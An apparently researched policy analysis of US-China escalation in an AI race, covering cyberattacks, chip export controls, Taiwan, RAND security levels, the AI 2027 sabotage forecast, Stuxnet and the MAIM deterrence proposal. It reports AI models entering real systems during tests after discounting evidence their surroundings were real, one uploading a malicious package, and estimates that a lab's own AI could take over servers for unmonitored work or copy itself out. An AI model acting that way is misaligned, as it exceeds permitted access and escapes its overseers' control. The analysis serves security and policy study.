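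Wargames and surveys support the same conclusion. *Cyber and Crisis Escalation* (Schneider, 2017) reviewed six games that the US Naval War College held between 2011 and 2016. In five of them, players launched cyberattacks only after destructive attacks with conventional weapons. *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains* (Kreps and Schneider, 2019) reports a survey experiment in which Americans were less willing to support military retaliation for a cyberattack than for a physical attack, even when they judged the damage to be similar.

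Governments have practical reasons for this restraint. Cyberattacks rarely kill anyone, and the damage is often temporary. The victim may not be sure who was responsible, and can keep the attack secret if it doesn't want public pressure to retaliate. A cyberattack can also replace a military strike. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump called off planned air strikes on Iran, and American forces reportedly carried out a cyberattack instead.

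These findings may not apply to a race for superintelligence. States have mostly chosen targets whose loss their rivals could tolerate, so there are few recorded attacks on anything a government considered essential to its survival. A government could consider its AI project essential in this way. The survey and games also did not cover what people would do if they expected a rival to gain permanent military superiority within months.

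The closest precedent is perhaps Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme around 2010. Iran did not respond with military force, which fits the research. But Stuxnet did not end the programme, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Many other events came between the two attacks, so the first did not simply lead to the second. The case does show that the attacker can be the one to escalate, if sabotage fails and it still cannot accept the rival's project. Events follow the same order in *AI 2027*, where Washington asks for strike plans six months after its cyberattacks fail.

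Confidence in cyber weapons can be dangerous too. For *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran a crisis wargame with 580 players. Some teams had a cyber weapon that could disrupt the enemy's nuclear command system, and some knew that their own system was vulnerable. Teams that trusted their cyber weapon planned more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. This was a greater danger than fear of vulnerability, which did not push players into using nuclear weapons first. A government that expected AI to give it an overwhelming advantage in hacking might also trust its cyber weapons too much.

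On this evidence, a single theft, even a valuable one, is unlikely to provoke a military response. The risk is higher if thefts and attacks continue while one side sees its position steadily worsening. *AI 2027* has troop movements begin soon after the first exchange, which is probably the least plausible step in its scenario. Governments could reduce the risk of military escalation by keeping their replies in cyberspace and telling each other privately what those replies are meant to achieve.

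### How each side could misread the other

Governments often have to react before they know what has happened. In the story, a state has clearly stolen Agent-2, and Washington correctly blames China. But Russian spies are also trying to steal the model, and if they had succeeded by a similar method, the United States might have attacked the wrong country.

Even when a state knows who broke into its network, it may not know why. An intruder with enough control over a server to copy a model could also corrupt or delete it. *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (Buchanan, 2017) argues that states break into each other's networks partly to learn about threats, but a state that discovers an intruder has to consider that it may be preparing an attack. If an American agency entered DeepCent's network only to find out how advanced its models were, it would look much like an agency preparing to disable them.

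Existing suspicions make a harmless explanation harder to believe. In August 2026 the NSA (2026), the FBI and a US military cyber unit warned that QTFY, a hacking group linked to China, was targeting military systems and critical infrastructure. Access to such systems can be used for spying in peacetime and sabotage in war. An AI company that found the same group in its datacentre's systems would have good reason to fear sabotage.

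AI agents can also break into systems without any government's approval. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models entered real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the models had been told the exercise was a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a similar intrusion by one of its models, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google had confirmed Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

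No government is known to have mistaken any of these for a state attack. But suppose an American model had entered a Chinese military contractor's network during a crisis. Even if Washington truthfully called it an accident, Beijing would have little reason to believe it, because a government that had attacked deliberately would say the same. Companies could reduce the risk by keeping test systems physically disconnected from the internet and by giving investigators full records of what a model did. Sharing those records with a rival would be harder, because they might reveal how the model works.

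### Chip controls and countermeasures

By August 2027 in the story, AI is doing most of OpenBrain's research, and American officials worry that a country six months behind could be defenceless against cyberattacks. They tighten restrictions on chip exports to protect their lead. They also ask the Pentagon to plan strikes on Chinese datacentres as a last resort, but no attack has taken place before the story splits into its two endings.

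The chip controls have the clearest real counterpart. Washington's November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad followed an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese customers from datacentres in Southeast Asia. Officials suspected the company of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed a month later. In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head, as ABC News reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

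Later that month the Commerce Department blacklisted seven companies. Six have links to Megaspeed and the seventh is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). The department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not state that any had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes. The line between smuggling and lawful business was also unclear in these cases, because Chinese companies could rent chips in Malaysia without importing them.

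The new restrictions could slow Chinese developers considerably. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. The newspaper's sources also think the restrictions could push Z.AI's delayed model into 2027.

China's most powerful economic response is to restrict mineral exports. It dominates the supply of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons. It introduced controls on some of them in April 2025 and widened the controls that October (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). China suspended the wider controls after Trump and Xi reached a trade deal. On 9 November 2026 it extended that suspension, which also covers industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, to 10 January 2027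 (Business Standard, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10*, 2026).

The American rule on rented chips came a week later. China's foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, Global Times reported in *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Yet within days China extended a separate suspension of its restrictions on critical mineral exports to the United States until 27 January 2027, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

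China was similarly careful in August when it responded to American restrictions on its telecoms and other equipment. It tightened export controls on drones and drone parts, blacklisted six American entities and began a security review of imported printers and copiers. A commerce ministry spokesperson called the response "overall restrained" and warned of further measures if Washington added new restrictions, according to China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026).

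Escalation has slowed because both governments would lose something if the trade truce collapsed. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have delayed action against Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. This restraint may not last. China's two suspensions of its controls expire in January, and their short terms let Beijing threaten to restore the controls every few months. In the scenario, economic interests also restrain both governments until they believe the AI race will decide which country dominates the other.

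### Why Taiwan is part of the AI race

TSMC has its main factories in Taiwan, a self-governing island that China claims as its territory. In *AI 2027*, the company still makes more than 80% of American AI chips in August 2027, so Chinese hawks see action against Taiwan as a way to cut off the American project's chip supply. Some Communist Party members had already discussed a blockade or invasion a year earlier.

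Their urgency comes from how fast the gap is growing. OpenBrain's AI systems make its research on algorithms 25 times as fast as it would be without them, while DeepCent's make its research ten times as fast, so each month China falls behind by another 15 months' worth of ordinary progress. China has also lost its last spy at OpenBrain. A Chinese leader who believed these numbers could conclude that war now would be less harmful than defeat later.

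Even so, an attack on Taiwan would be a poor way to catch up. It would stop the supply of new chips but leave American companies with those they already had. By Epoch AI's estimates, Huawei would need about 26 years at its 2026 rate to match Nvidia's 2026 output. China would also lose its supply of smuggled Taiwanese-made chips. It probably could not keep captured factories running, because they depend on foreign machines, materials and engineers.

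A Chinese attack on Taiwan makes more sense as a way to stop the United States from pulling further ahead. It would work only if American companies still needed many more chips to reach superintelligence. It would risk a war between two nuclear powers and badly damage China's economy. TSMC already makes some advanced chips in Arizona, and new factories outside Taiwan would make the American project less dependent on the island, but replacing Taiwan's output would take years.

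The same dependence gives the United States a stronger reason to defend Taiwan. Each side could therefore see the other's military preparations as part of the AI race, even when they have another cause. China's claim to Taiwan is much older than modern AI, and its military exercises around the island have mainly concerned Taiwan's political status and foreign support for it. There is no public evidence that Beijing has considered an attack to slow American AI.

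### Talks that could interrupt the chain

In the story, China also tries diplomacy, since as the weaker side it has more to gain from a limit on AI development, but its overtures to American diplomats lead nowhere. American officials consider how the two countries might halt research if AI systems escaped control, and how they could monitor an agreement, but still prefer to extend their lead. Two months later, after a leak reveals that OpenBrain's newest model may be working against its makers, China and several other countries call for a pause. By then DeepCent is only two months behind, and the Americans fear that stopping alone would give China the lead.

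The real US and Chinese governments have made more diplomatic progress than the fictional ones. By September 2026, Trump and Xi had agreed to hold talks on AI, and Washington then announced a channel for reporting AI incidents. When China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over distillation, it repeated in the same statement that it was willing to talk. These contacts could help resolve a misunderstanding, but neither government has accepted a limit on its own AI development.

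Kokotajlo and colleagues conclude that the race to superintelligence will end in "war, a deal, or effective surrender". They reason that the leading country will eventually gain a decisive military advantage, and its rival will have to fight, negotiate or submit before that happens. The conclusion depends on the lead becoming decisive. If Chinese developers stay a few months behind and AI changes military power more slowly than in the story, the two countries could keep competing for years, with more espionage and trade restrictions but without a war or a treaty.

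## Why cyberattacks may fail against a hardened datacentre

A hardened datacentre is one whose owner has prepared it for attack by a capable state. It has an air gap (no network connection to the outside world), internal compartments, vetted staff and physical protection. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent has already hardened its main site when American cyberattacks begin in February 2027, and the attacks do little immediate damage. Whether real attacks would also fail depends on their aim. An attacker might want to steal the model's weights, corrupt or slow the research, or destroy equipment, and a project that is well protected against one of these can still be vulnerable to another.

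### What each kind of attack needs

An attacker has to reach the weights and then get several terabytes of data out of the building, though this can be done slowly. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, assumed that a frontier model would take up ten terabytes in April 2027 and asked whether an attacker could steal it within two months. A steady leak of two megabytes per second would be enough. An air gap removes this route. Where a datacentre needs some outside connection, a strict limit on outgoing traffic nearly closes the route, because copying ten terabytes at 100 kilobytes per second would take more than three years. The attacker would then need someone to carry storage devices past the guards, so the most secure sites ban personal devices and supervise everyone who comes in.

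Algorithmic secrets are much harder to protect than model weights because they are so small. Dean's test is whether a spy can obtain one of the ten most valuable kilobytes of the past month's research, an amount an employee could memorise. He wrote that stealing secrets takes about a million times less bandwidth than stealing weights, but his figures, one kilobyte and two terabytes a month, differ by a factor of two billion. An air gap does little to stop an employee from passing on what they remember. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes compartments the central principle of defence. If each researcher knows only part of a method, no single spy can reveal all of it.

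To sabotage research, an attacker has to get something into the datacentre but often doesn't need to get anything out. For example, altered training data could make a model worse, and faulty code could make experiments misleading. If the datacentre is air-gapped, the attacker needs an insider, a compromised supplier or contaminated data to get in. After that, the attacker usually can't see whether the sabotage is working or adjust it. Separating systems into compartments stops the sabotage from spreading, and requiring two people to approve every important change makes a single insider less dangerous.

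Backups limit the damage once somebody notices an attack. If a project backs up its work every day, an attack that deletes everything sets it back about a day, but one that quietly corrupts results for six weeks could set it back six weeks, because the recent backups contain the same errors. A patient saboteur would therefore prefer small, lasting faults to obvious destruction. In Dean's forecast, both countries begin with covert sabotage for this reason and worry less about discovery as tensions rise.

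Destroying equipment remotely is harder still. The attacker has to control something physical, such as the power supply or cooling, and also defeat the safety devices that shut machines down before they overheat. Owners can put those devices on separate circuits that no computer can override. Spare chips help too, since a datacentre with 10% more than it needs can lose the extra ones without slowing down. Spares would be more expensive for China than for the United States, because China has far fewer chips and export controls make them hard to replace.

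Staff vetting matters for all three kinds of attack, but it is unlikely to be perfect. In January 2025, Dean polled about ten participants in a workshop on AI security. They gave a 51% chance that 200 top researchers on an American government project would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person, even if the government had selected the researchers to avoid this. They gave 32% for a Chinese project. If everyone is equally likely to be compromised, the American figure implies a 30% chance for a group of 100 and 97% for a group of 1,000. Reducing the number of people with access helps a lot, but even a small project should assume it might have a spy.

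### RAND's five security levels

The standard scale for AI security comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which defines each level by the attackers a system should be able to withstand. RAND identified 38 methods of stealing a model and consulted more than 30 experts on how to stop them.

| Level | Attackers | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 and several days |
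| SL2 | Professional hackers making untargeted or low-priority attacks | Up to $10,000 and several weeks |
| SL3 | Leading criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders | Up to $1 million, several months and about 10 experienced people |
| SL4 | Leading intelligence agencies in their standard operations | Up to $10 million, a year and about 100 people |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Up to $1 billion, several years and about 1,000 people |

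RAND recommended two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that an attacker who defeats one still faces others. At SL5, developers would keep the weights on a completely isolated network except when customers were using the model. RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not the upper ones. Some thought the measures for SL3 would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about limits on outgoing data, which some considered extremely useful and others ineffective and very disruptive to legitimate work.

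RAND's security scale is an incomplete guide to sabotage because it covers only the theft of model weights. A datacentre could meet every requirement for protecting weights and still lose its electricity.

### How well developers protect their models

American developers have improved their security but remain well short of SL5. In December 2024, Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at SL2, thought Google might be at SL3, and expected the leading American project to reach SL3 during 2026. That forecast was about right or slightly optimistic. On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. The reviews put both companies at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), or below SL3, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed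 Hackers* (Mehta, 2026).

Insiders and contractors are a particular weakness. Anthropic describes itself as highly protected against most attempts to steal its weights, but its security standard excludes theft by employees who can get access to the systems that process the weights. The forum post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* criticised this exclusion because a hacker who takes over such an employee's account gets the same access. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, on the day the company began a limited release. *Closing the AI Security Gap* treats this as the most serious of several recent lapses at Anthropic. Using a model without permission is much less serious than copying its weights, but the incident shows how a company can lose control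 of access it has given to someone else.

*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by November, AI companies were hiring from American intelligence agencies to help them resist foreign spies. Anthropic then delayed training its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. In a passage from his announcement quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Dario Amodei called this delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

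Much less is known about the security of Chinese datacentres, which would be the targets of American retaliation. Many Chinese developers publish their weights, so they have little reason to spend money protecting them from theft, but the developers would still need protection from sabotage. Dean expected China to become more secure than the United States for part of 2027, because the Chinese government would move researchers and chips into one guarded zone while American datacentres remained scattered. In reality, Chinese developers have not merged in this way.

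### What SL5 would take

The most detailed plan for SL5 is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), written by a non-profit task force that includes security staff from the leading AI companies. Unlike RAND's scale, the first draft, published in March, covers tampering and disruption as well as theft.

In this design, the whole research network is air-gapped. Smaller "weight enclaves" inside it hold the most sensitive models and run only code that the company has tested and approved. Each enclave occupies a single building with a physical limit on the data that can leave. Staff must carry larger transfers between enclaves on encrypted storage devices. The buildings are shielded to stop signals from leaking out, and nobody enters the protected areas alone.

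These measures would slow research even if nobody attacked. Developers increasingly want to train one model across several distant datacentres, which must exchange a lot of data to do this. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that such training may be impossible if the data has to travel on physical devices. RAND's version of SL5 would also require a company to put security ahead of keeping its systems running. For example, engineers could not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix an urgent fault.

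Current AI chips lack some of the required protections, and chipmakers need years to add them. Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether anyone can reliably detect malicious material in training data, or whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. General datacentre standards were not written for securing AI datacentres. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft published by the US standards agency NIST in July 2026, analyses the gaps.

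The task force wants the slowest parts ready by 2028 or 2029, so that a company could then move to SL5 within six months. The team is building mock SL5 datacentres with the leading companies, according to MATS, a research training programme. Such preparation may be essential. In a November 2024 poll that Dean reports, 15 of 27 workshop participants doubted that an AI project could reach SL5 in under six months, even if the government made this its top defence priority and spent more than $100 billion. Seventeen thought no company would do it without government help and either legal pressure or strong incentives. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, RAND's lead researcher, Nevo, has proposed a national programme to reach SL5.

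### The *AI 2027* forecast of sabotage

Dean's forecast estimates how much the US and China would slow each other's research with cyberattacks during 2027. It uses two measures of AI ability. The research multiplier is how many times faster a company's research on algorithms goes with AI's help than without it. The hacking horizon is how long a team of five top professionals would need for a hacking task that the AI has a 50% chance of completing.

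| | April 2027 | August 2027 | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security of American weights | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
| Security of Chinese weights | SL4 | SL4 | SL5 |
| American hacking horizon | 24 hours | 400 hours | 200,000 hours |
| Chinese hacking horizon | 10 hours | 100 hours | 4,000 hours |
| American research multiplier | 5 | 25 | 1,000 |
| Chinese research multiplier | 4 | 10 | 200 |
| Slowdown of Chinese research | 3% | 10% | 40% |
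| Slowdown of American research | 2% | 3% | 5% |

The multipliers in the table already include the effects of sabotage. In August, for example, Chinese research runs at ten times its normal speed after a 10% slowdown, so without sabotage the multiplier would have been 10 ÷ 0.9, or about 11.1. In December, the Chinese multiplier would have been 200 ÷ 0.6, or about 333. The American multiplier would have been about 1,053 instead of 1,000.

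One of the forecast's footnotes wrongly says, in its August example, that China cut the American progress multiplier from 27.78 to 25, a 10% reduction. The main text and table apply the 10% to the Chinese project. China slowed the American project by only 3%, so the American multiplier would otherwise have been about 25.8.

In the forecast, retaliation therefore achieves little at first and much more by the end of the year. Sabotage by both sides raises the American advantage in research speed only from 2.3 to 2.5 times in August, but from about 3.2 to 5 times by December. Dean tentatively expects that in 2028 both countries will approach a limit that favours defence, as their AI systems find and repair more of the flaws in their own software.

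Even the December figure only slows the Chinese project, so that research that would have taken 30 days takes 50. This may explain why some OpenBrain researchers and executives in *AI 2027*, who argue in October against slowing down, think that sabotaging DeepCent enough to protect the American lead would probably require physical strikes.

Each project's own AI is also a security risk. Dean estimated a 50% chance that DeepCent's best AI would be able, by December, to take over enough of its own servers to run unmonitored work, and a 10% chance that it would be able to copy itself out of the datacentre. For OpenBrain's more capable AI, his estimates were 80% and 30%. An air gap gives less protection against an AI that is already inside it, especially if that AI also writes the security software.

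### How far to trust the 40%

The 40% slowdown depends on a fiftyfold American lead in hacking ability, 200,000 hours to 4,000. Dean based the necessary lead on the same January 2025 poll of about ten people. Respondents imagined that China's AI could handle hacking tasks lasting one day, then estimated how much longer the American AI's tasks would have to be for sabotage to gain the United States at least an extra month within three months. Their combined answer was about 23 days. One month in three is a slowdown of roughly a third, and Dean took the result to mean that the United States would need a lead of between ten and fifty to one.

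This is weak evidence for a slowdown at the end of 2027. The participants were considering a Chinese AI that could do tasks lasting one day, but the forecast applies their answer to one that can do tasks lasting thousands of hours. A defender that capable might already have found most of the flaws that an even better attacker would look for. The question also didn't specify that the target had an air gap or SL5 protection, which DeepCent has by December.

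The fiftyfold lead is uncertain. Dean started with scores on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking problems from professional competitions. Because he expected AI to solve all of them by the end of 2026, he estimated later hacking ability from the growth of the research multiplier, assuming the two rise together. His December figures do not quite fit this method. A straight line on a logarithmic scale between OpenBrain's August and December figures gives a hacking horizon of about 13,000 hours at a multiplier of 200. If DeepCent's AI followed the same pattern, the American lead would be only 15 to one, which is below the poll's answer of 23 but still within Dean's wider range.

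The early failure is better supported because it requires assuming only that the two countries' AI systems are still fairly evenly matched. The American lead in hacking horizon is 2.4 to one in April 2027 and four to one in August, and the participants thought a much larger lead was necessary for an attack to succeed. The small slowdowns in those months are still guesses.

### What the attackers could still reach

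In *AI 2027*, only 40% of China's AI compute is inside the protected zone when the American attacks begin, so the zone's air gap can't be the whole reason the attacks fail. Attacks on DeepCent's chips outside the zone could have delayed experiments or made researchers distrust their results. DeepCent might have limited the damage by moving its most important work inside the zone first, but the work left outside would still have been disrupted.

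The threat of attack can slow China even when no attack succeeds. By August more than half of China's compute is in the zone and DeepCent controls nearly all the rest, but it leaves out chips at sites without strong security because it fears American hackers. If those sites held 5% of the country's compute, the project would lose the use of that compute without the United States doing anything. China would also have to pay for guards, new buildings and relocating its researchers. An American government that wanted only to slow China down might count this as a success, although it would have pushed China into building a datacentre that is much harder to attack later.

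Even the protected zone needs electricity and cooling. DeepCent's datacentre is next to the Tianwan nuclear power station, so it depends less on long power lines than most datacentres. Faults in transformers, pumps or their control systems could still disrupt it. Generators and batteries can keep machines running long enough to save work in progress, but few sites could replace the output of a large power station for weeks.

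Cyberattacks have cut off power supplies before, but only briefly. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours, partly by operating equipment manually. A datacentre that saved its work frequently would lose little from an interruption of that length. Attackers could do more damage by destroying large transformers, which can take a year or more to replace. An attack on equipment at a nuclear power station could endanger civilians, and China might treat it as an act of war.

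Supply chains are another way past an air gap. The datacentre has to bring in chips, software, spare parts and new training data, and someone could tamper with any of them before they arrive. Chips smuggled into China may be especially risky, since the buyer can't ask the manufacturer to confirm where they have been. Inspectors can test a sample of the chips, and a quarantine network can hold new data and software until staff have checked them. These checks take time, so a project in a hurry to use new chips has a reason to skip some.

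### What Stuxnet achieved

Stuxnet, a computer worm, is the best-known case of sabotage across an air gap. It targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where thousands of centrifuges spun uranium gas to separate the form needed for nuclear fuel and weapons. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, and the worm is thought to have entered on portable storage devices or contractors' computers. It then changed the speed of the centrifuges to damage them while showing the operators normal readings, so the failures looked like ordinary breakdowns.

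In December 2010, Albright, Brannan and Walrond of the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that the Stuxnet worm might have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges installed at Natanz (*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*). They relied on international inspectors' reports, which showed that Iran had replaced about that many in late 2009 or early 2010. The evidence is circumstantial because Iran's centrifuges often broke down anyway.

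Estimates of the delay vary even more. David Sanger reported in The New York Times in June 2012 that Obama administration officials thought American cyberattacks had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Some experts were sceptical, because enrichment had recovered quickly. Ivanka Barzashka argued in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) that Iran's enrichment capacity had grown while the worm was supposedly doing the most damage. She thought the attack might have helped Iran in the long run by exposing weaknesses it could then fix.

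The sceptics have the better case on total output, since Iran kept producing more enriched uranium. But Iran might have expanded faster without the worm, so the attack may still have caused a delay. It is reasonable to conclude that Stuxnet broke many machines and slowed the programme by at most two years, and possibly by very little.

Even a short delay could matter to an AI project. A six-month delay was short for Iran's decades-old nuclear programme, but it is about as long as the current American lead in AI. But Stuxnet took years to prepare. Its makers needed detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment and reportedly tested the worm on similar centrifuges. AI datacentres replace their hardware and software much more often than an enrichment plant does, so a weapon that took years to design might be obsolete before anyone could use it. AI could shorten the preparation by analysing the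 target's software faster, though it would still need information about what the datacentre contained.

Stuxnet's builders also benefited because Iran did not expect this kind of attack. The worm became public only in 2010, after it had spread outside the plant. China would expect sabotage, particularly after stealing an American model. Its engineers could compare readings from independent sensors and investigate unexplained failures sooner than Iran's did.

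### AI for attackers and defenders

By 2026, AI had made it much easier to find flaws in software. Amodei, writing about Claude Mythos Preview, called such models "tools of global and national strategic consequence" and warned that they could disrupt critical infrastructure and national security. Attackers and defenders can both use these models. An attacker needs only one usable flaw, while a defender has to find and fix as many as possible. But the defender can search its own code before deploying it.

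In the short run, AI probably helps attackers more than defenders at ordinary companies and power suppliers. Suppose AI finds the same flaw for both sides on the same day. If the attacker needs a week to exploit it and the defender needs a month to test and install a fix, the system is exposed for about three weeks. AI can write the fix faster, but engineers may still have to wait for a planned shutdown to install it. Some industrial equipment runs for decades on software that its manufacturer no longer updates. The systems that supply a datacentre with power and cooling could therefore stay vulnerable longer than its computers.

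Defenders may do better over several years, as they remove old flaws and use AI to check new code before release. But many people in the field do not expect the contest to end. "We're going to be doing this forever," security professionals told Tucker (2026), in *Attackers are targeting open-source AI just as Big Tech is embracing it*. Both this view and Dean's prediction of a limit that favours defence in 2028 could be right. Ordinary companies keep adding software, which can bring new flaws, but the core of a hardened datacentre can run a small amount of code that rarely changes. This gives its defenders a realistic chance of finding nearly all of the flaws in that code.

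People will still make mistakes in setting up and running these systems, like the configuration error behind the Claude incidents of 2026. Such mistakes would be more likely if staff had to disconnect a datacentre in a hurry, as Chinese staff might if China began hardening only after a crisis started. The 2026 evidence includes no public case of AI sabotaging an air-gapped AI datacentre, so it is more informative about the power and software companies around such a site than about the site itself.

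The United States also has an advantage over China because its models are better at hacking. Epoch AI puts the leading open-weight models six to seven months behind in this skill. If Chinese defenders have nothing better, American agencies could use some flaws for about half a year before Chinese models could find them. That would be enough time for a serious attack on a connected datacentre, but attackers would first have to get inside an isolated one.

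This advantage is smaller for software that both countries use. When an American company fixes a flaw in such software, Chinese users can usually get the fix too. The United States could keep the flaw secret and exploit it, but American datacentres would then remain vulnerable to anyone else who found it. Software that only China uses doesn't create this dilemma. As China replaces American technology with its own, American agencies may have more flaws they can safely keep secret, although the software would also be harder for them to obtain and study.

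## Threatening sabotage to deter a rival

If sabotage could reliably stop a rival's AI project, the threat alone might deter the rival. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed a strategy based on this idea with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack. Under MAIM, a country that tries to dominate others through AI can expect its rivals to disable its project before it succeeds.

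### How MAIM would work

Like Katzke and Futerman's argument, the proposal assumes that superintelligence would let its owner overpower every other country, so rivals have a strong motive to stop its development. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think these rivals also have the means, because frontier AI depends on huge datacentres that are hard to hide or defend. They therefore argue that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) already describes relations between the leading AI powers. They also recommend that governments keep their AI projects vulnerable to sabotage.

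The threat would escalate in steps. A government would first spy on its rival's project, then sabotage it covertly, for example by corrupting a training run. If that failed, it could move on to open cyberattacks, then physical strikes on datacentres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting with mild measures gives the rival a chance to back down. It also lets the attacker find out whether stronger ones are necessary, as *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out. That paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence.

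To keep this arrangement stable, governments would tell each other which activities they would not tolerate and how they would respond. They would also build datacentres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and gradually open their projects to inspection. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers the early critics and sets out the main red line, an "intelligence recursion" in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement.

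The threat can work only if the rival knows where the red line is and believes that crossing it will bring an attack. The country making the threat also has to detect a crossing in time, and its attack has to delay the rival long enough to matter. Critics have found problems with each of these conditions.

### Seeing the red line and noticing a crossing

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI becomes more dangerous gradually. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, call this a "salami slicing" problem, because a country can advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. For example, METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to. If so, research sped up a great deal without any single event that a foreign government could have identified as crossing a red line. MIRI adds that a model built for ordinary programming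 may also be good at AI research, and that even developers cannot predict how capable their next model will be.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a red line does not have to be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. But the automation of research has no clear start, whereas a large blackout is obvious. A company could cross a vague line without realising it, and its government might then see the response as an unprovoked attack.

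Even a clear red line is of little use if a country cannot tell when its rival has crossed it. Satellites can find a datacentre but cannot show what its chips are doing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hoped that the threat of sabotage would persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a country cannot credibly threaten to punish something it can detect only through inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can rely on espionage at first and inspections later. This would avoid the circularity only while spies can see inside the rival's project.

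MIRI also worries that an intelligence recursion could finish before anyone could respond, but Hendrycks and Khoja say most forecasts allow months to years between its start and superintelligence. *AI 2027* is near the low end of that range, since most of its American project's acceleration happens between April and December 2027. Eight months would be enough to launch an attack already prepared, but Stuxnet took years to develop. A government relying on MAIM would therefore have to get into its rival's systems well before any crossing, and the rival might mistake the intrusion for an attack.

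MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large datacentres. Both are easier to observe, but restricting them would also delay many of AI's benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that inspection could make earlier lines possible, which narrows their disagreement with MIRI.

### Causing a delay that matters

Developers can usually restore their work from backups, so sabotage may only slow a project. Their chips differ in type and location, so an attack designed to destroy hardware is unlikely to reach most of them before somebody cuts the power. According to MIRI, the United States and China often sabotage each other in tabletop exercises, including those run for *AI 2027*, but the attacks slow AI development without stopping it. MIRI acknowledges that this is a small sample, and players' choices are weak evidence about how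 real machines would fail.

Missiles have limits too. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja's essay, which answers an earlier RAND commentary that Mazarr helped write, describes AI development as much more fragile. The largest datacentres give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground, most AI companies have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Protecting all of this would slow a country down in the race.

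An attacker might need hundreds of strikes to destroy a country's whole AI industry, but only a few to interrupt its largest training run. Cutting off the supply of chips from Taiwan would risk the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent.

How much delay an attack must cause also depends on the attacker's aim. Suppose the United States is 12 months from superintelligence and China is 18. An attack that sets the American project back six months would let China catch up. If China wanted to keep both countries from building superintelligence, it would have to attack repeatedly, and American engineers would learn from each attempt.

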